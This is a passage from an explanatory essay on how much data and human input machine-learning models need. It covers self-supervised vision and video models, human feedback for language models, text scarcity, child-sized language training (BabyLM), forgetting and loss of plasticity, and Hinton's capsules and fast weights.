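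In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a network of 6.7 billion weights at Meta without captions or labels. The network learned to give matching outputs for different crops of a photograph and to predict the representations of hidden patches. To compare it with other networks, they froze each one and trained a single layer on top for each task. V-JEPA 2's tests used a slightly larger add-on, the same for every model.

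| Test | Trained without labels or captions | Best caption-trained rival |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 88.4% (DINOv3) | 89.3% |
| ObjectNet, harder photographs of objects, accuracy | 79.0% (DINOv3) | 80.2% |
| Outlining objects in a scene (ADE20k), overlap with the true outlines | 55.9% (DINOv3) | 42.7% |
| Judging distance indoors (NYUv2), error, lower is better | 0.309 (DINOv3) | 0.494 |
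| Recognising movements in video (Something-Something v2), accuracy | 75.3% (V-JEPA 2) | 69.7% |
| Recognising activities in video (Kinetics-400), accuracy | 86.6% (V-JEPA 2) | 89.4% |

Captions still have a small advantage for naming what is in a picture, which makes sense because they usually name things and seldom give their outline, distance or direction of movement. A network with 22 billion weights, trained on 3 to 4 billion labelled photographs, scored 89.5% on ImageNet, under slightly different conditions, and 74.3% on ObjectNet, a harder test. By 2025, networks trained on unlabelled photographs had come within about a point of the best results from labels on ImageNet and had done better on ObjectNet.

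These models trained without labels, but people still chose their training data. Siméoni and colleagues started with about 17 billion pictures from public Instagram posts and kept 1.7 billion that covered many subjects evenly. They added pictures similar to those in standard research collections and drew a tenth of the training batches from ImageNet, without its labels. At 4,096 pictures per step, that comes to about 320 views of each ImageNet photograph over the first million steps. In a shorter experiment, a model trained on the full mixture scored 87.2% on ImageNet, compared with 84.8% for one trained on uncurated pictures. On a test with thousands of plant and animal species, the scores were 87.0% and 70.1%. V-JEPA 2 also trained on videos from Something-Something v2 and Kinetics, without their labels, and its developers then tested it on both datasets.

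Researchers also used labels to check whether training was working. After about 200,000 steps, DINOv3 kept getting better at classifying images but got worse at outlining objects, which the researchers noticed by testing it on labelled pictures. They fixed this by making the network keep the same pattern of similarities between image patches as an earlier version of itself, which they needed the labelled tests to choose.

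### What people still supply to language models

A model that has only been pre-trained continues text rather than answering questions. Given a question, it might produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. People teach it to answer mainly through written demonstrations, preference ratings and tasks with checkable answers.

OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), the forerunner of ChatGPT, is the best-documented case. It was built on GPT-3, which had learned from about 300 billion tokens of text. Contractors then supplied answers to about 13,000 prompts, as Ouyang and colleagues reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). If the answers averaged 300 tokens each, they came to about 4 million tokens, or one for every 75,000 in pre-training.

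Contractors also ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A second network, the reward model, learned from these rankings to give higher scores to the answers people preferred. If it scores one answer 2 and another 1, it predicts that a person would prefer the first with a probability given by the logistic function of the difference, here 0.73. If the person did prefer the first, training widens the gap. The language model then learned by reward, using these scores. Each ranking covered at most nine answers and so held at most about 18 bits. All the rankings together held at most about 600,000 bits, less than a twentieth of the information in ImageNet's labels. Yet people preferred the finished model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time.

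Such a small signal can change so much because it mostly selects among things the model already does. The amounts have grown since. For Llama 2 (2023), Meta pre-trained the model on 2 trillion tokens, then used about 27,500 written demonstrations and 1.4 million comparisons between answers. DeepSeek's R1 (2025) relied more on tasks with checkable answers, using about 80,000 questions in mathematics, code, science and logic. Most leading developers no longer publish such figures, so it is hard to know how much human work goes into the newest models.

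Language models now get nearly all their knowledge from unlabelled text, but developers still use labels to train them to do what people want. These labels are human demonstrations and preferences, and good ones cost far more than labelling a photograph "dog".

### Whether the supply of text is running out

Relying on unlabelled text raises a new concern about its limited supply. At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, Ilya Sutskever said that pre-training as the field knew it would end, because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet. He called data the fossil fuel of AI, much as Hassabis had compared the internet to coal and oil the year before.

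The best-known estimate, from the 2024 version of Villalobos and colleagues' *Will we run out of data?*, puts the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The figure allows for differences in quality and for training on some text more than once. The paper projected that developers would be using the whole stock between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued.

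DeepSeek's 14.8 trillion tokens were about a twentieth of the estimated stock of 300 trillion. If the largest training sets grew 2.5-fold a year, they would reach 300 trillion in a little over three years and the top of the estimated range in about four and a half. The date is therefore not very sensitive to the estimate of the stock, but it is sensitive to the assumed growth rate.

Sutskever's warning and the estimate are about text in general, whereas Silver and Sutton warned of a shortage of data good enough to improve a strong model in mathematics, coding and science. That shortage would come first and may already have begun. It would also explain why developers have turned to reward training in mathematics and code, where models can produce their own attempts. But Google DeepMind credited its 2026 gains partly to more computing power, so a shortage of text has evidently not stopped progress.

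The results with pictures also suggest that the number of tokens is a poor guide to how much models can still learn from unlabelled data. DINOv3 did better after its developers discarded nine tenths of the pictures they had collected. SimCLR gained from hundreds of passes through the same photographs, because each pass used new crops and colours. Text is harder to alter without changing its meaning, but developers can get more from it by choosing it better. Video is the other obvious source of unlabelled data, and LeCun thinks it is needed in any case.

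### Whether text can teach a model about the physical world

LeCun argues that text leaves out most of what a model needs to know about the physical world, and that a model can learn the rest by predicting representations of video. The sentence about the jug and the glass shows that text contains some physics. The dispute is about how much it contains and whether a model can apply it to a real scene.

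The best evidence for the video half of the claim comes from robots. After V-JEPA 2 had learned from over a million hours of video, Assran and colleagues froze its encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. It learned to predict the representation of the next frame, given the arm's next movement. For each task, the system received a photograph of the goal. It predicted the results of 800 possible movements, kept those whose predicted representations were closest to the goal's, and refined them over several rounds. It then made one movement and planned again.

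The robot arms were in two laboratories that did not appear in the recordings. The system picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. A rival system trained to imitate robot operators succeeded in 15% and 10%. A version that planned with a video generator, which predicts pixels, never succeeded at this task and took four minutes to plan each movement, compared with 16 seconds. However, there were only 10 trials of each kind in each laboratory, people supplied photographs of the intermediate steps, and the researchers had to try several camera positions to find one that worked. Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) report in *V-JEPA 2.1* that the next version raised the success rate at grasping by 20 points.

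Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, compared different kinds of pre-training more directly. They gave four frozen encoders of the same size the same kind of predictor and planner, and had them control a simulated robot. Both V-JEPA encoders succeeded almost every time on clean images. With noisy or partly hidden images, V-JEPA 2.1 completed 83 of 180 attempts, compared with 12 for an encoder trained partly on captions and 1 for an encoder trained to reconstruct pixels. The encoders had learned from different videos, so the training objective may not explain the whole gap. However, an older V-JEPA model with a tenth of the training data did about as well as V-JEPA 2 when the encoders were tested alone.

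Predicting pixels looks worse still in *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which gave eleven video generators pairs of almost identical pictures with opposite outcomes. For example, a box might stay on a table in one picture and fall in the other because it sits a few millimetres further over the edge. A model got credit only if its videos showed the right outcome for both pictures, so random guessing would score 25%, and a model that always showed the box falling would score zero. The best model scored 18.3%. Part of the shortfall may come from the scoring, which counted an unclear video as wrong. But the models were no more likely to change their prediction when the box crossed the tipping point than when it moved the same distance without crossing it. When the prompt stated the outcome, the best model's score rose to 73.7%, so it could usually draw the right outcome but couldn't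 work out which one it was.

This result supports LeCun's long-held view that predicting pixels is the wrong objective. But Luo and colleagues gave the same pictures to Gemini 3.6 Flash, a language model that also takes images, and asked for the outcome in words. It changed its answer at 61% of the crossings and at only 15% of the other steps. An AI agent that wrote code to measure the picture came close to the exact tipping point, and adding a physics simulator changed only 4 of its 761 predictions. Much of these systems' skill, including their grasp of when a box tips over, comes from text. The video generators lacked an accurate reading of the scene.

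The two kinds of model scored about the same on another new test. Villar-Corrales and colleagues had models match sounds to videos of the events that made them, and videos to sounds. Only physical understanding would identify the right pair. JEP-AV, trained on video and sound without labels, scored 65.5%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 65.3%, and people scored between 84% and 99%. On earlier tests, which measured whether a model is more surprised by impossible events than by possible ones, V-JEPA models had done well while language models that take images often stayed near chance. So the language models have either caught up or are better suited to the newer kind of question.

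None of these tests settles the claim about text alone, because Gemini also learned from images. A fair test would need a model trained without images, and the leading developers no longer build their main models that way. The results do count against the stronger claim that language models are a dead end for physical reasoning, since one matched or beat models trained on video. LeCun still has a good case when it comes to robots, which have to predict the result of each movement within seconds and have no time to write a program to measure the scene.

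## Whether gradient descent needs too much data and forgets too easily

A shortage of text would matter less if models learned as much from a page as people do. In March 2017, six months before his remarks to Axios, Hinton told Jack Clark in the interview *Adapting ideas from neuroscience for AI* (Clark, 2017) that machines might take longer to match people at reasoning and at learning from very few examples than at recognising speech. Some researchers blame the learning rule for models' need for so many examples, and others think children start with advantages that text can't supply. A network that keeps learning new things also tends to lose old ones, and may eventually lose much of its ability to learn.

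### Words for a child and words for a model

Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated that language models receive 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as children do. His code for a chart of the gap, *Figure from Frank (2024) "Bridging the Data Gap"* (2024), uses simple formulas for the number of words a person encounters. The low estimate is 100,000 words a month. The high estimate is a million a month, plus another 250,000 a week after the age of five, presumably from reading.

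| Age | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 million | 60 million |
| 10 | 12 million | 185 million |
| 20 | 24 million | 435 million |
| 80 (extending the same formulas) | 96 million | 1.9 billion |

Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger is not always better*, estimate that American children encounter under 100 million words by the start of adolescence. The technical report *Motif 3* (2026) describes a current model pre-trained on 12.5 trillion tokens of text, or roughly 9 trillion words at about three quarters of a word per token. That is between 20,000 and 400,000 times as many words as a 20-year-old has encountered, and nearly 5,000 times the high estimate for a whole life.

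These ratios exaggerate the difference in efficiency because the model learns much more than a child does. Its training text covers dozens of languages, program code and most academic subjects. A fairer comparison is to train a model on as much language as a child receives and test it only on abilities a child has.

### The BabyLM contests

The BabyLM Challenge has done this every year since 2023. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes the current rules. One English track allows 100 million words of training text, another allows 10 million, and a new track covers English, Dutch and Chinese. The standard English text combines speech to children, recorded conversations, film subtitles, children's stories and simple encyclopaedia articles.

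The main grammar test, BLiMP, presents pairs of sentences such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. In the first contest, the best models came within a few percentage points of human scores on grammar, according to Wilcox and colleagues. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models in the third contest matched a Llama model with 70 billion weights on BLiMP. Those models still fell short of both Llama and people on language-understanding tasks.

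*Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best BLiMP score in the 2026 contest, as of 6 May, was 80.75%, from a model trained on about 100 million words. Models trained on 10 million words score lower. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) listed their own two models and the eight best from other entrants as of 8 September, and the ten scored between 67% and 73% on BLiMP.

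The highest overall score on the 10-million-word track was 42.25. It came from Qiushi Engine, an AI system at Zhejiang University that read the literature, designed the methods and ran the experiments on its own. The score is an average of nine tests, and two of them lower it considerably. Those two measure how well a model predicts people's reading times and the order in which children learn words, and the winner averaged only 4.1 on them. It averaged 53.15 on the seven language tests.

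The separate tests show what models don't learn from a child-sized amount of text. In one, the model has to say what is in a box after someone has moved things in and out of it. Charpentier and colleagues gave this test five possible answers, so guessing would score about 20%, and the ten models scored between 17% and 29%. On everyday physical knowledge, they scored between 36% and 41%, where guessing would score 37.5%. A five-year-old, who has heard between 6 and 60 million words, knows where a toy is after seeing someone move it.

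BabyLM models also have advantages that a child doesn't. Since 2025 the rules have allowed ten passes through the text, so a model on the larger track can process a billion words. Earlier contests had no limit, and more passes gave better scores. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, object that an infant hears each sentence only once. They also note that entrants may choose their own text. Speech to children made up only about 10% of the 2024 winner's training text and none of the 2025 small-track winner's. They find that even with these advantages, models trained on child-sized data generally score below people on syntax.

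Their criticism makes the efficiency gap look larger but weakens one explanation for it, that speech to children is especially good teaching material. If that were true, models should improve when they train on more of this speech, but Bazin and colleagues found that realistic text had mixed effects on the scores.

### What children start with

Frank suggested three reasons why children need so few words. They have concepts before they have language, they see and touch what people are talking about, and they learn in conversation with people who respond to them.

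The BabyLM organisers have tried to test two of these. One track adds pictures to the text. In 2024 no entry beat the organisers' models, and in 2025 the only entry averaged 49.0 on the language tests, while the organisers' best text-only model scored 63.0. Another track lets a small model write and then learn from a larger model's response. The 2025 winner, which scored 54.4, wrote the endings of stories, and a Llama teacher rewarded it for coherence, readability and creativity. Both tracks imitate childhood poorly, since captioned pictures are very different from what a child sees at home, and a grade is very different from a conversation. The results show that adding another kind of data doesn't automatically help, but we can learn little from them about what a child gets from seeing.

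Hinton told Clark that acting on the world helps in understanding it but isn't essential. He pointed out that if it were, "then astrophysics is in trouble". People born blind are evidence that no single sense is essential either.

Evolution's contribution is harder to assess. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth 2 bits, or about 750 megabytes in total. That is far too little to set 100 trillion synapses individually, so evolution can't have stored a vocabulary there. Hinton pointed out on GV's podcast that reading is also too recent for evolution to have prepared people specifically for it. But 750 megabytes is plenty for a good network design and a few useful expectations. Seven-month-old infants, for example, can learn a pattern such as ABA from a few made-up words and recognise it in new ones.

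Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026), in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, tried to build in this sensitivity to patterns. A standard transformer chooses earlier words to attend to and copies information about those words. Some parts of their network instead copy a description of the relation between two words, such as how well they match on several learned measures. When trained on 10 million words, this design did better on grammar than matched standard transformers. With 100 million words, their best model ranked sixth of 55. The better starting point helped, but the result is still well short of what an infant does.

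All these entries improved by changing the network, the data or the objective. The organisers also used backpropagation to train two models of their own on the same 100 million words. A plain GPT-2 scored 55.4 on the language tests, while GPT-BERT, which has a more careful design and predicts both hidden words and next words, scored 63.0. So a good part of what looks like wasteful learning comes from choices other than the learning rule, though the rule may still be responsible for the rest. A direct test would train the same network on the same small body of text with two different rules. The large comparisons of learning rules used about a million labelled photographs, so they give little indication of which rule does best when data is scarce.

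### Forgetting

The case against gradient descent is stronger when the data arrive in sequence. Take a unit with two inputs and two weights, both starting at 0. In task A both inputs are 1 and the target is 1. Gradient descent raises the two weights equally until each is 0.5, and the unit gets task A right. In task B the first input is 1, the second is 0, and the target is 0. Gradient descent lowers the first weight to 0 and doesn't change the second, because its input is 0. The unit now gets task B right, but its output on task A has fallen to 0.5.

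Weights of 0 and 1 would solve both tasks, and gradient descent finds them if the examples of A and B alternate. When it trains on B alone, the objective doesn't penalise errors on A. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen reported this effect in 1989, when a network that had learned the ones in an addition table forgot them while learning the twos. They called it catastrophic interference, now usually known as catastrophic forgetting.

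Benjamin Grewe, a neuroscientist in Zurich, blames backpropagation. In Nickl's interview *How AI Can Learn Better* (2026), he complains that today's networks adjust all their parameters for every task, as if every synapse in the brain changed each time a person learned something. He wants local learning rules and networks of specialised parts, in which only the relevant part learns. His group has tested networks of this kind on simple problems, such as predicting how several bodies move under gravity. Grewe says they perform better than conventional systems when someone removes a body or changes how the forces combine.

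His diagnosis mixes the network's design with its learning rule. Specialised parts are a feature of the design, and backpropagation can train them. DeepSeek's V3, the base model for R1, has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion of them for any one token, and training on that token mostly adjusts the experts that processed it. A network trained with a local rule would also have forgotten task A in the example, because each weight there changed using only its own input and the unit's error.

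The usual remedies for forgetting don't change the learning rule. One is to mix old examples with the new ones, which works but requires keeping the old data. Another, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2017, estimates how much each weight matters to earlier tasks and penalises changes to the important ones. Yang and colleagues used a third in their BabyLM entry. While training the model to find information from earlier in a passage, they added a term to the objective that kept its predictions on ordinary text close to what they had been. Both models they trained this way outperformed one that just continued training.

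Developers of large language models mostly avoid forgetting by shuffling the training text, so that subjects are mixed together throughout training. Animals can't do this because they have to learn from events in the order they happen, as does a robot or a personal assistant that learns on the job.

### Losing the ability to learn

In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues reported in *Nature* that long training can damage a network's ability to learn anything new. They call this loss of plasticity, which is distinct from forgetting old knowledge.

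Researchers built a long series of tasks from ImageNet. In each, they trained a network to tell two classes apart, such as a kind of dog and a kind of boat, on 600 shrunken photographs of each, then tested it on 100 new photographs of each. Before each new pair, they reset the weights into the output units and kept the rest. They never tested the network on old pairs, so forgetting couldn't lower its score. With a standard learning rule, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% by the 2,000th, about what a network without hidden layers achieves. In another test, a network learned 5 classes of small photographs and then 5 more at a time, up to 100. At the end it was about 5 percentage points less accurate than a network trained from scratch on all 100.

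Three changes went along with the decline. The weights grew, which makes each step smaller relative to them. The activities of different units became more alike, so the network had fewer distinct features. More units also went silent, and a rectified unit whose total input is negative for every example gets no gradient, so it stays silent.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backprop, recycles the least useful units:

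1. For each hidden unit, the computer keeps a running estimate of its usefulness, based on how active it is and how large its outgoing weights are.
2. At a very slow rate, it picks the least useful units. At one in 10,000 per update, a layer of 1,000 units would lose one every ten updates.
3. It gives each of those units new random incoming weights and sets the outgoing weights to zero, so the network's output doesn't jump.
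4. It protects the new unit from replacement for a while, so that gradient descent has time to find a use for it.

Networks trained this way kept their initial ability to learn new tasks. Shrinking all the weights slightly at each step and adding a little noise also helped a lot, while some popular techniques, including the Adam optimiser and dropout, made learning new tasks harder. In 2025 some of the same researchers reported that resetting single weights instead of whole units works better in small networks and in networks that rescale their activities at each layer, as transformers do.

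The researchers concluded that gradient descent isn't enough for learning that never ends, and needs a random component that doesn't follow the gradient. Their experiments are the best evidence for a defect in the learning rule itself. But the defect is modest, since the remedy keeps backpropagation and also randomly reinitializes a few units at a time. It also arises when the task keeps changing, which seldom happens in pre-training.

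### Capsules

Hinton's own proposals for learning from less data also kept gradient descent but changed the network. Capsules, groups of units that each describe one feature's position and angle, were meant to reduce the number of views a network needs of each object. He published an early version in 2011 and the best-known one, with Sara Sabour and Nicholas Frosst, in 2017.

Suppose a network has learned that the centre of a face lies 3 units above the mouth and 1 unit above the nose. In a picture with a mouth at height 2 and a nose at height 4, both parts predict a face centred at height 5, so there is probably a face there. If the face moves up by 10, both predictions move up by 10 and still agree. The network doesn't have to learn what a face looks like in the new position, because the positions of the parts relative to the face haven't changed. If the nose is at height 4 but the mouth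 is above it at height 6, the predictions are 5 and 9, and the network should find no face. Capsules do the same with lists of 8 or 16 numbers, which can also represent angle, size and thickness.

Each lower capsule at first divides its output equally among the higher ones. Over three rounds, it sends more to those whose pose matches its prediction. Hinton and his colleagues compared the resulting network with an ordinary convolutional one:

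| Test | Capsule network, error | Convolutional network, error |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.25% | 0.39% |
| Two digits, one largely on top of the other | 5.2% | 8.1% |
| Digits slightly stretched and rotated, not seen in training | 21% | 34% |

The last row matters most for Hinton's argument. Both networks had trained on digits that were shifted around the image but not otherwise distorted, and both got about 99.2% of ordinary digits right. The capsule network did better on views that were not in its training data. Hinton wanted to reduce the need for training data in this way, though this result covers only handwritten digits.

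The capsule network's success didn't carry over to more varied pictures. Its error on CIFAR-10 was 10.6%, even after averaging seven networks, when the best convolutional networks were below 4%. "Dynamic Routing Between Capsules" suggested that capsules try to account for everything in an image, and that the backgrounds in CIFAR-10 vary too much for them to do so.

The other obstacle was the size and speed of capsule networks. In the MNIST network, each of the 1,152 lower capsules used a separate table of 128 weights to make a prediction for each of the 10 digits, which took about 1.5 million weights in all. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the same layer would need nearly 150 million, more than twice as many as the whole network that won the 2012 contest. The repeated rounds of routing are also slow, and Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google complained in 2019 that chips and software designed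 for standard layers ran capsules badly. Developers could get much of the same robustness by training ordinary networks on more pictures and on altered copies of them.

Hinton moved on to capsules that learn without labels, and in 2021 he published a design called GLOM, beginning the paper by saying that it didn't describe a working system. The leading vision models of 2025, such as DINOv3, are transformers with no built-in representation of pose. One part of the capsule idea survived. *Deep Learning for AI* observes that attention also uses groups of units that each carry a list of values, and routes information according to how well the lists match. The other parts, which were supposed to reduce the amount of data needed, lost out to methods that used more data.

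### Fast weights

Hinton's other proposal, fast weights, has had more success, mostly under another name. In an ordinary network, activities change with every input, and weights change slowly over many examples. Fast weights would change at a speed between the two and serve as a short-term memory. Synapses in the brain also change at many speeds.

Hinton gave Clark the example "John didn't like Bill because he was rude to Mary". The part after "because" is itself a sentence, and a network should process it with the same units and weights as the whole. But those units aren't free if they are still holding the first half. Fast weights can store the first half in the connections and restore it later. They can also hold more than the activities can, since a network with 1,000 units has 1,000 activities but a million connections.

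Jimmy Ba, Hinton and colleagues made this work in 2016 with a simple rule. At each step, every fast weight shrinks by a fixed proportion, then grows by a learning rate times the product of the activities at its two ends. Suppose four units stand for "c", "k", "9" and "8". The network receives "c9", giving activities of (1, 0, 1, 0), and then "k8", giving (0, 1, 0, 1). With a learning rate of 0.5 and a decay of 10% per step, the fast weight linking "c" and "9" ends at 0.45, and the one linking "k" and "8" at 0.5. If the network then receives "c" alone, the fast weights add 0.45 to the unit for "9" and nothing to the unit for "8". The network has learned the pairing from one exposure, without backpropagation changing any weight.

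The main test used this kind of puzzle with longer strings of letters and digits. With 20 hidden units, the fast-weight network got about 2% of the answers wrong, while an LSTM, the standard network with memory at the time, got about 60% wrong. With 50 units, the LSTM also got about 2% wrong, so the fast-weight network's advantage was in capacity, as one would expect from Hinton's argument.

The computer can get the same answer without changing any weights. It keeps the two earlier patterns, measures how similar each is to the new one, and adds them up in proportion to that similarity. "c" has a similarity of 1 with the first pattern and 0 with the second, which gives the same 0.45 for "9" after decay. This is attention, the central operation of a transformer. Hinton told GV that fast weights amount to a very simple, linear transformer in which the same list of numbers serves as the query,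 the key and the value. A standard transformer learns separate versions of these three and turns the similarities into probabilities.

The attention version runs better on present hardware because fast weights don't suit training in batches. A batch of 128 texts would need 128 separate tables of fast weights. For 1,000 units, that is 128 million extra numbers, and the chip has to fetch each one to use it only once. Storing the earlier patterns instead takes less space until a text is longer than the number of units, and the 2016 network did this too. *Deep Learning for AI* suggests that future hardware may use weights where they are stored, which would remove the disadvantage.

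### Learning while in use

Attention lets a language model pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. One mechanism behind this is the induction head, a part of a transformer that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. This has the same effect as what Ba and Hinton's network did with "c" and "9".

This ability partly addresses the limit Hinton named in 2017, but a network needs a lot of training data to develop it. Charpentier and colleagues found that BabyLM models don't learn reliably from examples in a prompt, and they cite evidence that induction heads appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is about one to two times the high estimate of how many words a person encounters in 80 years.

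What a model learns from its prompt also disappears when the conversation ends, and several groups have tried to make it last. Titans, a Google design that Ali Behrouz and colleagues published around the start of 2025, includes a small memory network whose weights change by gradient descent as the model processes text. Surprising inputs change the weights more, and old contents gradually decay, so the network closely resembles fast weights. It can hold more text than attention can efficiently keep, but it is still a memory for the current document.

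SEAL, which an MIT group published later that year, permanently changes the model's weights. The language model writes its own training examples about a new passage and fine-tunes itself on them. It learns to write more useful examples by being rewarded when it later answers questions correctly. The model keeps what it learned without needing the passage in its prompt, but it did worse on earlier passages as these updates accumulated.
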